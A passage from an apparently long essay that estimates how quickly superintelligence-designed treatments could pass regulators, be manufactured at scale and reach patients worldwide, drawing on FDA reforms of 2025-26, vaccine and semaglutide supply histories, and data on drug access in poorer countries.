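Early access also had disappointments. The virus soon became resistant to AZT taken alone. Many doctors prescribed it to infected people who still felt well, but Concorde, a European trial of 1,749 such people, found in 1993 that starting early didn't help them live longer. Doctors could also judge HIV drugs quickly because the death rate was high and they could count the virus in the blood, which isn't true of most diseases.

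### A treatment for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the condition die in infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation, tested it in animals, and had it ready in six months. The FDA took a week to allow its use. KJ received the first dose in February 2025 and two more that spring. By May he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines.

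The doctors could move quickly because they knew what was wrong, a single wrong letter in one gene. The fatty particles that carried the editor go mostly to the liver, where the edit was needed, and doctors can tell within days from ammonia levels whether a patient is improving. The team had also spent years on similar liver diseases, and suppliers contributed some of the materials. Superintelligence might design such treatments for thousands of inherited diseases. But heart disease and dementia seldom have a single error to correct, and a 60-year-old who feels well has far less reason to accept an untested treatment than KJ's parents had.

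The FDA allowed one child to be treated but did not approve a product. In February 2026 it published draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, for companies developing made-to-order treatments for genetic conditions with a known cause. The guidance offers another way to show that a treatment works when a randomised trial may be impossible, but it does not create a new approval pathway, and companies must still meet the existing legal standards (McDermott, *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*).

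### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has also tried to speed up ordinary drugs. A pilot announced in June 2025 gives some companies a voucher for a review lasting one or two months instead of six or more, with the same standards for safety and effectiveness, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The short review follows about 60 days of preparatory talks and two or three weeks of initial checks, so the process takes around four months in total. The first approval, for an antibiotic, came in December 2025. By July 2026 the agency listed nine approvals, including a gene therapy for young children with sickle cell disease.

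Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told PBS that a review this short "just does not have scientific precedent" and that the FDA lacked the staff to do it thoroughly. The agency delayed several early reviews, which two regulatory experts told Reuters they found reassuring. Critics also saw political favouritism in the choice of drugs. The consumer group CSPI (2026) counted 22 drugs with vouchers, 10 of them from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. That overlap doesn't prove favouritism, since large drugmakers were likely to have both vouchers and pricing deals. But in April President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it awarded three within a week.

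BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, was out of office by mid-May. By November the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs but awarded no vouchers since his departure. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relays a Reuters report that new applications are no longer advancing, though an FDA spokesperson said the work was continuing. Drugs still in the queue may go back to reviews of 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

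A second reform cuts the number of pivotal trials the FDA normally expects from two to one. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in February 2026 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Companies must still provide supporting evidence, such as laboratory studies or results from similar drugs. The law had allowed single-trial approvals since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Rare diseases and cancer already benefited most from such approvals, so the change matters mainly for common diseases, according to AJMC. Companies usually run the two trials side by side, so dropping one saves money and volunteers more than it saves time.

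Requiring one trial instead of two also changes which mistakes regulators make. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial by luck, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach phase 3, half of them work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. Requiring two successes would let through 405 good drugs and probably no useless ones. Requiring one would let through 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, or fewer if the supporting evidence helped screen them out. That seems worthwhile for fatal diseases. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports concerns from former FDA officials about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

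The third reform is to send trial data to the FDA as it comes in. The FDA announced in April 2026 that AstraZeneca and Amgen had each started such a trial in cancer patients, and that it had received and checked data signals from AstraZeneca's. It hopes eventually to remove the gaps between phases. Federal officials say that about 45% of a drug's 10 to 12 years of development is "dead time", mostly paperwork and administration (KIRO 7, *Federal officials want to cut down drug trial times*). That looks high, since set-up, gaps, data checks and review together made up about 30% of the ten years in the earlier count. Regulators who look at results continually must also set a stricter threshold for success, because each look gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective by luck.

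The last group of changes aims to start human testing sooner. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department, compares the United States with its rivals:

- In Australia a trial can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan.
- China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying.
- American companies may start 30 days after the FDA receives an application, but ethics reviews and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months.

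American companies also take an average of 380 days between requesting a first meeting with the FDA and applying, partly because they run tests that it doesn't require. The department thinks that clearer rules could save 6 to 12 months. On 15 September, the FDA formally launched a pilot to speed up early drug research (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*), and by November its acting commissioner was describing strong interest (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*). But Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, says in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most early delays happen at the hospitals and clinics that run trials.

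The table estimates what each reform could save at best:

| Change | Months saved | Results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review in one or two months | about 10 | 12 approvals, but no new vouchers since May |
| Data sent to the FDA during trials | up to 14 | two trials started |
| One pivotal trial instead of two | 0 to 8 | draft guidance |
| Simpler start to human testing | 6 to 12 | pilot launched |

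The 14 months are idle time between phases and time spent checking data. The eight-month figure is based on the assumption that two trials would have competed for the same patients. Even if all four reforms worked perfectly, they would save at most 44 months of the roughly 14 years the process takes, including discovery and animal tests. More than ten years would remain, mostly spent recruiting and following patients.

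### Approving harm or withholding benefit

A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. The first mistake is much more visible. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The victims of a late approval are harder to identify, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. AIDS patients were unusual because they knew which drugs they wanted and organised to get them.

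How much caution is worthwhile depends on the drug. Suppose a good drug would save as many lives each year as a harmful one would take, and that a harmful drug would stay on sale for five years before anyone noticed. (The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for about that long before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes.) Let p be the chance that ten extra months of review would catch a harmful drug. The extra months are worthwhile if 5p > (10/12)(1 − p), so p must be above about 14%. At present only about 8% of applications fail at review, and not all of those drugs are dangerous, so a long review of a drug that could save many lives looks hard to defend. But strict reviews also discourage companies from submitting weak applications, which the 8% doesn't capture. For a drug that treats a mild illness, the potential harm is much larger than the benefit, so a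 slow review makes more sense.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) reached a similar conclusion. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial. The paper weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, and calculated that regulators should accept a chance of roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1% to 2% for prostate cancer.

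### Would superintelligence make governments bolder?

If superintelligence produced drugs that clearly worked, each month of waiting would cause more deaths, and voters would know it. Governments loosened their rules for AIDS and COVID-19 when many people were dying and a treatment seemed close. Competition between countries would also push governments to loosen rules, since the American reforms of 2026 were partly a response to China's lead in early trials.

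Rules might also become stricter. People who fear that superintelligence might escape human control may not want to take drugs it designs, and a regulator could reasonably ask for more testing of a treatment that billions of healthy people would take. Regulators would also have more work, since ten times as many good drugs would mean about ten times as many applications. The FDA has lost about 20% of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). AI could do much of the checking, but regulators would need a system that they trusted and that didn't belong to the applicant.

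The US government has recently promised faster drug reviews while holding back some vaccines. While Makary was promising reviews in a month or two, the FDA refused to consider Moderna's application for a flu vaccine based on the same technology as its COVID-19 vaccine, then reversed its decision. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on such vaccines. So better medicines wouldn't automatically get faster approval. Governments would most likely relax the rules for people who are dying, keep them strict for preventive medicines, and disagree with one another about the cases in between.

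### Could patients go round the regulator?

Since 2018 a federal "right to try" law has let Americans with life-threatening illnesses take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, if they have run out of approved options and the drug has completed phase 1. Patients would get a drug about eight years earlier than under the normal process, but at the success rates given earlier, only about one in seven drugs that pass phase 1 is eventually approved. If superintelligence raised the success rates in phases 2 and 3 to 80% each, nearly 60% would be approved, and patients who tried a drug early would be much more likely to get one that works.

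The FDA already approved more than 99% of requests to use experimental drugs outside trials, often within days, so it was never the main obstacle for these patients. The company also has to agree, and the law doesn't require it to. In 2023 Montana went further and allowed people who aren't seriously ill to use drugs that have passed phase 1, which could matter for treatments against ageing.

Patients can also get unapproved treatments from abroad. In the 1980s Americans with HIV set up buyers' clubs to import drugs the FDA hadn't approved, and clinics abroad now sell stem-cell and gene treatments with little evidence to support them. One American who had stem-cell injections in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke developed a growth of other people's cells in his spine. If a country approved a real rejuvenation treatment years before the others, the rich would fly there, and their results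 would put pressure on governments at home. Early sales could also make it harder to find volunteers willing to risk a placebo, which would delay the proof that everyone else was waiting for.

Neither route would help many people at first. A company that has made only enough of a drug for its trial may refuse everyone else, and a clinic abroad can treat only as many patients as it has doses.

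## How fast could treatments be made and delivered to billions of people?

After a regulator approves a treatment, the time needed to make it in quantity and get it to patients depends mostly on the kind of treatment. A company can make ten times as many pills by running more and bigger chemical reactors, but a hospital needs about ten times as many surgeons to do ten times as many operations.

| Type of treatment | Current scale | Rough cost | What limits growth |
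|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | over 3 trillion daily doses a year (all medicines, mostly pills) | under $40 a year for generic HIV pills | making the active ingredient |
| Injected proteins and peptides | 21–22 million people on Eli Lilly's weight-loss and diabetes injections | $149–349 a month for low doses of weight-loss drugs in the US | sterile factories, and filling the pens |
| Vaccines | 7.2 billion doses in 2024 | about $9 a dose | specialised factories |
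| Cell therapies | tens of thousands of patients since 2017 | $400,000 or more | a separate batch for each patient |
| Gene therapies carried by a virus | a few thousand babies with spinal muscular atrophy | about $2 million | growing enough virus |
| Operations | about 310 million a year | hundreds of dollars to over $100,000 | trained staff and hospital beds |

(The vaccine figures come from WHO's *Global Vaccine Market Report 2025* (2025), which puts total sales at $66 billion.)

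Pills are the best case. Giving everyone in the world one new pill a day would take about 2.9 trillion pills a year, so drugmakers would have to roughly double their output. Most pills contain small molecules, which are made with older, better-understood chemistry than peptides, short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Lilly says this makes its weight-loss pill, Foundayo, easier to produce in bulk than its injections (Eli Lilly's *Lilly breaks ground in Houston* (2026)).

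The size of the dose matters too. One dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine contains 30 millionths of a gram of mRNA, so a dose for each of eight billion people would take 240 kilograms. A year of semaglutide at the full weight-loss dose is about 125 milligrams, or 1,000 tonnes for eight billion people. Lecanemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, takes about 18 grams per patient per year. Treating ten million people would take 180 tonnes a year, probably several times companies' current output of all antibody drugs.

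Cell therapies are far harder to scale up. For the best-known kind, doctors collect immune cells from a patient with blood cancer and ship them to a factory, where technicians alter the cells to attack the cancer. The patient gets them back a few weeks later. A factory can't make one large batch for thousands of people, because each patient's cells are different. Lilly agreed in April 2026 to pay up to $7 billion for Kelonia, which is trying to alter the cells inside the patient's body instead. If that works, the treatment would become an ordinary injection.

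Gene therapies could matter most for ageing, because partial reprogramming currently uses a virus to carry genes into cells. Treating the eye takes very little virus, but treating the whole body would take a great deal. The dose of the gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy is proportional to weight, so a 70-kilogram adult would need as much virus as 14 five-kilogram babies. When Lilly opened its first factory for genetic medicines in May 2026, it said it had needed to develop manufacturing processes with no commercial precedent (Eli Lilly's *Lilly commits additional $4.5 billion across Indiana manufacturing sites* (2026)). A superintelligence trying to treat billions of people would therefore have good reason to look for a pill that did the same job, even if a gene therapy were easier to design.

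### Eleven billion doses in a year

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that manufacturers can move quickly. IFPMA's *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021*, a statement by the drug industry's international trade group and two others, says that output rose from zero to 11.2 billion doses in one year. That slightly overstates the speed, because companies had started making doses in bulk in 2020. Science Feedback's *COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers produced more than 11 billion doses in 2021* puts monthly output at 344 million doses in February 2021 and 1.3 billion in November, so output doubled about every 4.7 months.

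Much of this speed came from factories that already existed. The world was making billions of vaccine doses a year before the pandemic, and by late 2021 almost half of the COVID-19 doses delivered came from two Chinese companies that used the old method of growing the virus and killing it. The mRNA vaccines were new, but their makers converted existing buildings. In autumn 2020 BioNTech bought a factory in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis, along with its experienced staff, and was making mRNA there by February 2021. Health Policy Watch's *Massive increase in COVID-19 vaccine production may mean dose surplus by mid-2022* reports that 73% of the growth in output came from drug companies expanding their own capacity. They also signed 231 agreements to work with one another.

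Pfizer spent $500 million on manufacturing before it knew that its COVID-19 vaccine worked. It expanded its manufacturing network to 11 sites, some run by contractors, and made more than 3 billion doses in 2021. It also cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to 60 (Pfizer's *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*).

Paul Stoffels, then the chief scientist of Johnson & Johnson, said that expanding production took 18 months even in existing factories and would take other companies much longer (AFP's *Enough Covid vaccines to cover global population* (2021)). He was arguing against lifting patents, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But his company had just had production problems itself in early 2021, when workers at a contractor's factory in Baltimore mixed up the ingredients of two vaccines and spoiled up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses.

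### Three years without enough semaglutide

Novo Nordisk had a strong financial incentive to make more semaglutide, which it sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. American regulators had approved both by June 2021, and the company's sales of obesity drugs rose from 6 billion Danish kroner in 2019 to 82 billion in 2025, according to Novo Nordisk's *Strategic Aspirations 2025*. Yet Wegovy went on the American shortage list in March 2022 and Ozempic that August, and the FDA didn't declare the shortage over until February 2025 (FDA's *Declaratory Order* (2025)). Lilly's rival injections were also in short supply until December 2024.

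Novo's supply trouble started in December 2021, when a contractor that filled Wegovy syringes stopped deliveries because of quality problems. Novo later agreed to pay $11 billion for three filling plants, but they were already serving other drugmakers, so the purchase did little to increase the world's total capacity. Meanwhile, American pharmacies legally made large amounts of their own semaglutide, often in plain vials, which suggests the active ingredient was easier to get than approved, filled pens.

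The end of the shortage meant only that Novo could meet American demand, mostly from people who had a prescription and could pay. In *How Dave Ricks keeps Lilly looking beyond its hit weight loss drugs* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Ricks said that Lilly treats 21 or 22 million people and that perhaps 500 million might want treatment. Asked whether Lilly could raise production twentyfold, he said "Not anytime soon", because its processes could not be made much more efficient and new factories were expensive and slow to build. Healthcare Digital reports that WHO expects all makers of such drugs together to be able to supply about 100 million people by 2030, less than a tenth of those eligible.

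Ricks's remark about efficiency describes Lilly's present methods, and a superintelligence might well find better ones. Lilly's pill shows how much a better molecule can help, but Lilly licensed that molecule in 2018 and didn't get it approved until 2026.

### Thirteen doublings

Suppose a company can make one million courses of a new treatment a year, and eight billion people want one. Output has to grow 8,000-fold, which takes 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192. That takes 13 years if output doubles every year, and six and a half if it doubles every six months.

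| What grew | Time to double | 13 doublings at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine output, February to November 2021 | 4.7 months | 5 years |
| Novo Nordisk's obesity sales, 2019–2025 | 1.6 years | 21 years |
| People with diabetes or obesity treated by Novo Nordisk, 2019–2025 | 9.7 years | 126 years |

The last row is too pessimistic, because most of Novo's patients in 2019 were already taking insulin or other established products, and the company wasn't trying to double their number. The sales figure also reflects prices as well as quantities. The vaccine figure is too optimistic, because it covers only about two doublings, which came after a year of preparation.

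Monthly penicillin production did grow roughly 8,000-fold. American companies made about 400 million units in the first five months of 1943 and about 650 billion a month by the end of the war in 1945, or 13 doublings in about two and a half years. They found a better mould and learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes. But they started from almost nothing. Even 650 billion units a month was enough for only millions of patients a year, and reaching billions would have needed far more tanks.

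So initial production capacity matters a great deal. A pill that existing factories could produce at 100 million courses a year would need a little over six doublings in output to reach everyone, while a gene therapy that starts at 1,000 courses a year would need 23.

Exponential growth also means that most people wait until near the end. If output starts at one million courses a year and doubles yearly, and each person needs one course, treating all eight billion people would take about 12 and a half years, and half of them would be treated in the final year. If the roughly 160 million people over 80 went first, there would be enough courses for all of them in a little under seven years.

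### Could robots build the factories?

People who expect much faster growth think that AI would remove the shortage of workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to build more of everything, including robots. He calculates that if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output, production could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. He regards the estimate as conservative because it assumes no new technology and no superintelligence.

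At that pace, 13 doublings would take between 13 and 26 years. But that pace is for the whole economy, and medicine is a small part of it. A government could give drug factories priority over car factories and homebuilding, so they could grow much faster than the rest of the economy for a time. Drug factories would need to multiply thousands of times only for treatments that start out very scarce.

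The early years might be slower than Binder's main figure suggests. He expects total production to take several years to double after AI can do human work, and electricity generation to take about four years. Meanwhile, investors in robots would bid up the price of machinery and construction labor. Companies building drug factories would have to compete with them, so medicine could become more expensive to make at a time when superintelligence had invented many new drugs.

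*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, extends the claim of yearly doubling even to a heavily regulated economy. A reader who reposted the interview objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. In his essay, Binder responds to a similar worry by arguing that countries that refused the robots would fall behind those that accepted them. This argument is stronger for weapons than for injectable medicines. A country can import medicine, but its regulator will still want to know how the factory made it.

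Building a new drug factory can take five to ten years, according to an American executive order cited in Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s program to speed up US manufacturing buildouts is short on detail*. Lilly announced a $6.5 billion factory in Houston in September 2025, expecting it to operate within five years, and broke ground a year later. Robots could speed up construction, but they couldn't by themselves speed up planning permission or inspections. Before selling anything from a new plant, a company also normally has to show over several full batches that the product matches what it tested in patients. The FDA has started PreCheck, a program that advises companies on new factories before they apply to make a particular drug in them, and in July 2026 it chose seven of 80 applicants for the pilot (Anderson, 2026, *7 Facilities Pilot PreCheck for Faster Approval*).

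Biology also limits how quickly production can start. Many protein drugs come from living cells, which take about a day to divide, so growing a new batch from a small sample takes weeks. This delay hardly matters over ten years, but even a very well-run factory can't deliver any of these drugs in its first week.

### From the factory to the patient

Injecting eight billion people is easier than making eight billion doses. In June 2021 health workers were giving around 40 million COVID-19 vaccinations a day, a rate that would reach everyone in 200 days. But if a treatment required two weeks in hospital, eight billion patients would fill all of the world's roughly 25 million hospital beds for more than 12 years. Surgeons would need about 26 years to operate on everyone at today's rate. Robots could do some of this work, but robot surgeons would first have to be tested on patients, so they would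 probably take longer to introduce than robots that pack boxes. The world is already heading for a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030.

Unlike pills, many injections need refrigeration from the factory to the clinic. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine at first had to be stored at around −70°C. European Medical Journal's *Obesity care missing where demand is greatest, study shows* reports that generic semaglutide could cost as little as $28 per person a year to make, but that the need to keep it cold might still limit its use.

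Doctors also have to find the patients. Pills that cure more than 95% of hepatitis C infections have existed for over a decade, but by the end of 2022 doctors had diagnosed only about 36% of infected people and treated 20%. Nearly half of adults with high blood pressure don't know they have it. Superintelligence could help a lot, perhaps with a cheap blood test for many diseases at once, although people would still have to take the test. Patients would be easier to find for an ageing treatment, because doctors could offer it to everyone over 80.

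Vaccination shows how far delivery can get with cheap products and decades of practice. In 2025, 85% of infants received all three doses of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but only 33% of girls received a first dose of HPV vaccine, nearly 20 years after its first approval (WHO's *Immunization coverage*). According to Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts*, 13.5 million infants didn't get even one dose of the basic vaccine.

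Some people would refuse treatment. In the United States, where COVID-19 vaccines were free and plentiful from the spring of 2021, about one person in five never got a dose. Others accept a treatment and then stop. Ricks says that only 40% to 50% of the people who should take statins, which are cheap and well tested, do so, and thinks use of weight-loss drugs may level off at a similar share (Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *GLP-1 weight-loss drugs may never reach half of eligible patients*).

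Rejuvenation would probably be more popular than statins because people could see its effects, such as an 85-year-old neighbour taking up running again, whereas patients never see the heart attacks that statins prevent. A pill that slowed ageing in healthy 40-year-olds would have no such visible benefit. People who refused a treatment would lower coverage just as much as people who couldn't get it, but a model that counts both groups as harmed by slow medicine would overstate how much they would gain from faster medicine.

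## How unequally would treatments spread between and within countries?

Most new medicines go on sale in a few rich countries first and reach the rest of the world years later, or never. Wouters and Kuha (2024), in *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024*, tracked 119 medicines from the World Health Organization's list of essential drugs in 75 markets. About three quarters were first sold in the United States, Japan or one of six western European countries. The median delay after that first sale was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income, 6.9 in lower-middle-income and 8.0 in low-income countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed over four decades.

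Simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in the United States in September 1987 and in Bangladesh in January 1999. Kuha (2025) also estimates, in *Timing of launches of essential medicines across the world*, that if two countries in the same region have the same population but one is ten times poorer, the poorer country is only about 38% as likely in any given month to start selling a medicine it lacks.

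Suppose superintelligence designed a drug on the day it launched and regulators approved the drug four and a half years later, as in the faster case described earlier. At the old pace, the drug would go on sale in the median low-income country about twelve and a half years after superintelligence launched.

The average new drug reaches fewer countries than the medicines that turned out to matter. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman studied 642 drugs first sold between 1983 and 2002. On average, a drug had gone on sale in only 41% of the 76 countries studied within ten years, and in fewer than half within twenty. It took two years for a quarter of the drugs to reach the average high-income country and nine years for a quarter to reach the average low-income one. Some of the missing drugs mattered little, because better ones had replaced them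 or the disease was rare locally. But even among FDA-approved drugs, the average country got only 54% within ten years.

Access to new cancer drugs is even more unequal. *Availability, Timeliness of Availability of New Cancer Drugs Vary* reports that of 568 that went on sale between 1990 and 2022, 35% reached only one country and 28% reached more than ten. Between the early 1990s and 2022, the average high-income country went from gaining one new cancer drug every two years to gaining 8.7 a year, according to Scimex's *Less wealthy countries are missing out on new cancer drugs*. Upper-middle-income countries went from 0.1 to 1.5 a year, and poorer countries gained hardly any. The gap grew as researchers found many more cancer drugs, which suggests it could grow further if a superintelligence found ten times as many.

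Waits can shrink, at least among fairly rich countries. *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets* (Büssgen and Stargardt, 2022) found that the average wait in Europe fell from 37.2 months for drugs that first appeared in 2000 to 11.8 months for those that first appeared in 2017. Part of this fall may not be real, because the slowest countries had had less time to start selling the newest drugs. The median time before patients can get a new medicine still ranges from 56 days in Germany to 1,201 in Romania, according to the drug industry's latest European figures, reported in EFPIA's *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows*.

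A drug can also be legally on sale and reach almost nobody. In South Africa, private-sector pharmacies dispense at most 27% of newly registered medicines within five years of registration, according to *Trends in the utilization of medicines sold in the private sector*. In *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products in low-income and middle-income countries*, Mao, Hodges and colleagues (2025) measured how long 59 products, from bed nets to vaccines, took after their first sale to reach 20% of the people in poorer countries who could use them. Excluding COVID-19 products, the median was 5 years for prevention and 21 years for treatment. The 21-year figure is uncertain because the researchers filled in missing dates with the median for similar products, and 21 years appears suspiciously often in their results. Treatments still probably spread more slowly, since patients must first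 be diagnosed.

### Why companies stay away

Cockburn and his co-authors attribute the waits to the cost of entering each country. A company must usually apply to the national regulator, find distributors, persuade doctors and negotiate with whoever pays. Companies stay out if they expect to earn less than this costs, so small, poor countries get drugs last. The longer a drug has gone unsold in a country, the less likely a company is to start selling it there in the following year, partly because less of the patent remains.

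Long patents on the drug itself shortened the wait for new drugs by about 55%, compared with having no such patents, and the effect held in poor countries as well as rich ones. Strict price controls lengthened the wait by about 25%, or by more than 80% in a version of the analysis designed to better separate cause from effect.

Patents bring a drug to a country sooner, but at a price that few people there may be able to pay. The analysis also measures only how each country's laws affect its own patients. From the early 1970s until 2005, India granted patents on methods of making drugs but not on the drugs themselves. Its companies became very good at copying medicines and later supplied most of the HIV pills that Africans take. A study of how soon drugs reached India does not measure that benefit to patients in Africa.

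American drugmakers use the finding on price controls to defend high prices. Their lobby group, PhRMA (2026), says that Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, starts to pay for a new medicine three months after its first sale anywhere, compared with an average of 33 months for public insurers in other rich countries. The comparison leaves out what patients pay themselves. Since 2025 President Trump has pressed companies to charge Americans no more than other rich countries pay. If he succeeds, a low price in Portugal could lower the American price, and a company that would lose more in America than it gained in Portugal might delay selling there. The policy doesn't use prices from the poorest countries, but a broader version that did would threaten their access to new medicines too.

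Poor countries don't reliably get even the drugs that companies test on their citizens. AJMC (2025) reports that lower-middle- and low-income countries that hosted a drug's trials were less likely than richer hosts to authorise it within five years of American approval. According to Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical industry's medicine access efforts stall in poor nations, watchdog finds*, most drugmakers apply for approval only where they run trials, so countries without trials also have poor access.

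Superintelligence could lower some of these barriers without inventing anything. It could fill in the forms for 190 countries as easily as for one. Some regulators already accept or fast-track drugs that a trusted foreign authority has approved, and more might do so if an AI could check the evidence for them. But superintelligence couldn't make it profitable to sell a $100,000 treatment in a country of ten million poor people.

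### Six cases

| Treatment | First available | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1922 | about half the people with type 2 diabetes who need it |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | half of infected Africans by about 2016; about 77% of infected people worldwide in 2024 |
| Hepatitis C cure | 2013 | 20% of infected people by the end of 2022 |
| Semaglutide | 2017 | cheap copies reached India in March 2026, when sales of semaglutide and similar drugs there were enough for about one in 800 people with diabetes |
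| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | about 8% of people in low-income countries had a dose by the end of 2021, and about three quarters in high-income ones |
| Lenacapavir (HIV prevention) | 2025 | first generic doses in Africa after 17 months |

(The semaglutide figure assumes that one unit lasts a patient a month.)

Insulin is a discouraging precedent for equal access to new treatments. Its discoverers sold the patent to the University of Toronto for a dollar each because they wanted everyone to have it. A century later, three companies controlled more than 90% of the world market. The T1D Index, a database on type 1 diabetes, estimated that a ten-year-old who developed the disease in 2021 could expect to live another 65 years in a high-income country and 13 in a low-income one. Patients need insulin every day for life, along with refrigeration, syringes, regular blood tests and someone who can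 adjust the dose.

The HIV drugs that halved American AIDS deaths in the late 1990s cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. At the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, around 2% of those who needed them, and more than ten million Africans died of AIDS in the decade after 1996. Conditions began to change in 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. Rich governments set up the Global Fund in 2002, and the United States started its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Manufacturers put all three drugs into one pill, so nurses could run treatment in clinics without a doctor.

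Governments could also delay access to treatments. Under President Thabo Mbeki, who doubted that HIV caused AIDS, South Africa's government held back treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that more than 330,000 people died as a result between 2000 and 2005.

Hepatitis C should have been easier, since about 12 weeks of pills cure it. The first of the modern drugs, sofosbuvir, cost $84,000 a course in the United States. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a price of about $900 in 2014 and soon had local copies for far less. Health workers there screened about 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019. By 2023, the World Health Organization reported, Egypt had diagnosed 87% of infected people and treated 93% of those, or about 81% of everyone infected, compared with 20% worldwide. Cheap copies of the same drugs were available in most poor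 countries, so the difference came mainly from Egypt's decision to look for patients.

Rich governments bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked. Poorer countries relied on COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme that planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021. It delivered less than half of that, partly because it depended on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped exports when its own epidemic surged. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, 12.2 million of them in high- and upper-middle-income countries. They also estimated that another 599,300 people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021.

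That is only about 3% more, partly because poor countries have young populations and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. Using a separate model, Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick estimated that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths. Even so, COVID-19 vaccines spread faster than any other type of product in Mao and colleagues' sample.

### Cheap copies of a weight-loss drug

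Semaglutide's patent in India expired on 20 March 2026, more than eight years after American regulators first approved the drug for diabetes. Within two days, companies had put at least 16 generic versions on sale (Koul, 2026, *Semaglutide prices crash up to 90% as 15+ generics launch in two days*). Wegovy, a branded version, had cost at least 10,850 rupees a month, and the cheapest generic cost 1,300. By October, generics made up about 74% of monthly unit sales (Business Standard, 2026, *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry*). The American patent lasts until the early 2030s, so in this case a poorer country got cheap generics years before a rich one.

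Few Indians were taking semaglutide and similar drugs before the price cuts. Financial Express' *Weight-loss drug prices down 70-90% as generics hit the shelves* puts sales at around 120,000 units a month. If one unit lasts a patient a month, that was enough for about one in 800 of the country's 101 million people with diabetes. Analysts expected the price cuts to double sales within two or three months, which would still cover less than 1% of people with diabetes.

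Even at the new price, a year's treatment costs 15,600 rupees, roughly 7% of average income per person, and most Indians earn less than the average. The end of a patent can cut a drug's price by 90% in a weekend, but patients still have to pay the remaining 10%. Business Today's *Why is India's obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP 1 rush?* (2026) reports that by June the companies were struggling to find new obesity patients and to keep existing ones on treatment. Indian manufacturers have since turned to Latin America, Africa and other emerging markets, according to Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets* (2026).

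### Planning for poor countries in advance

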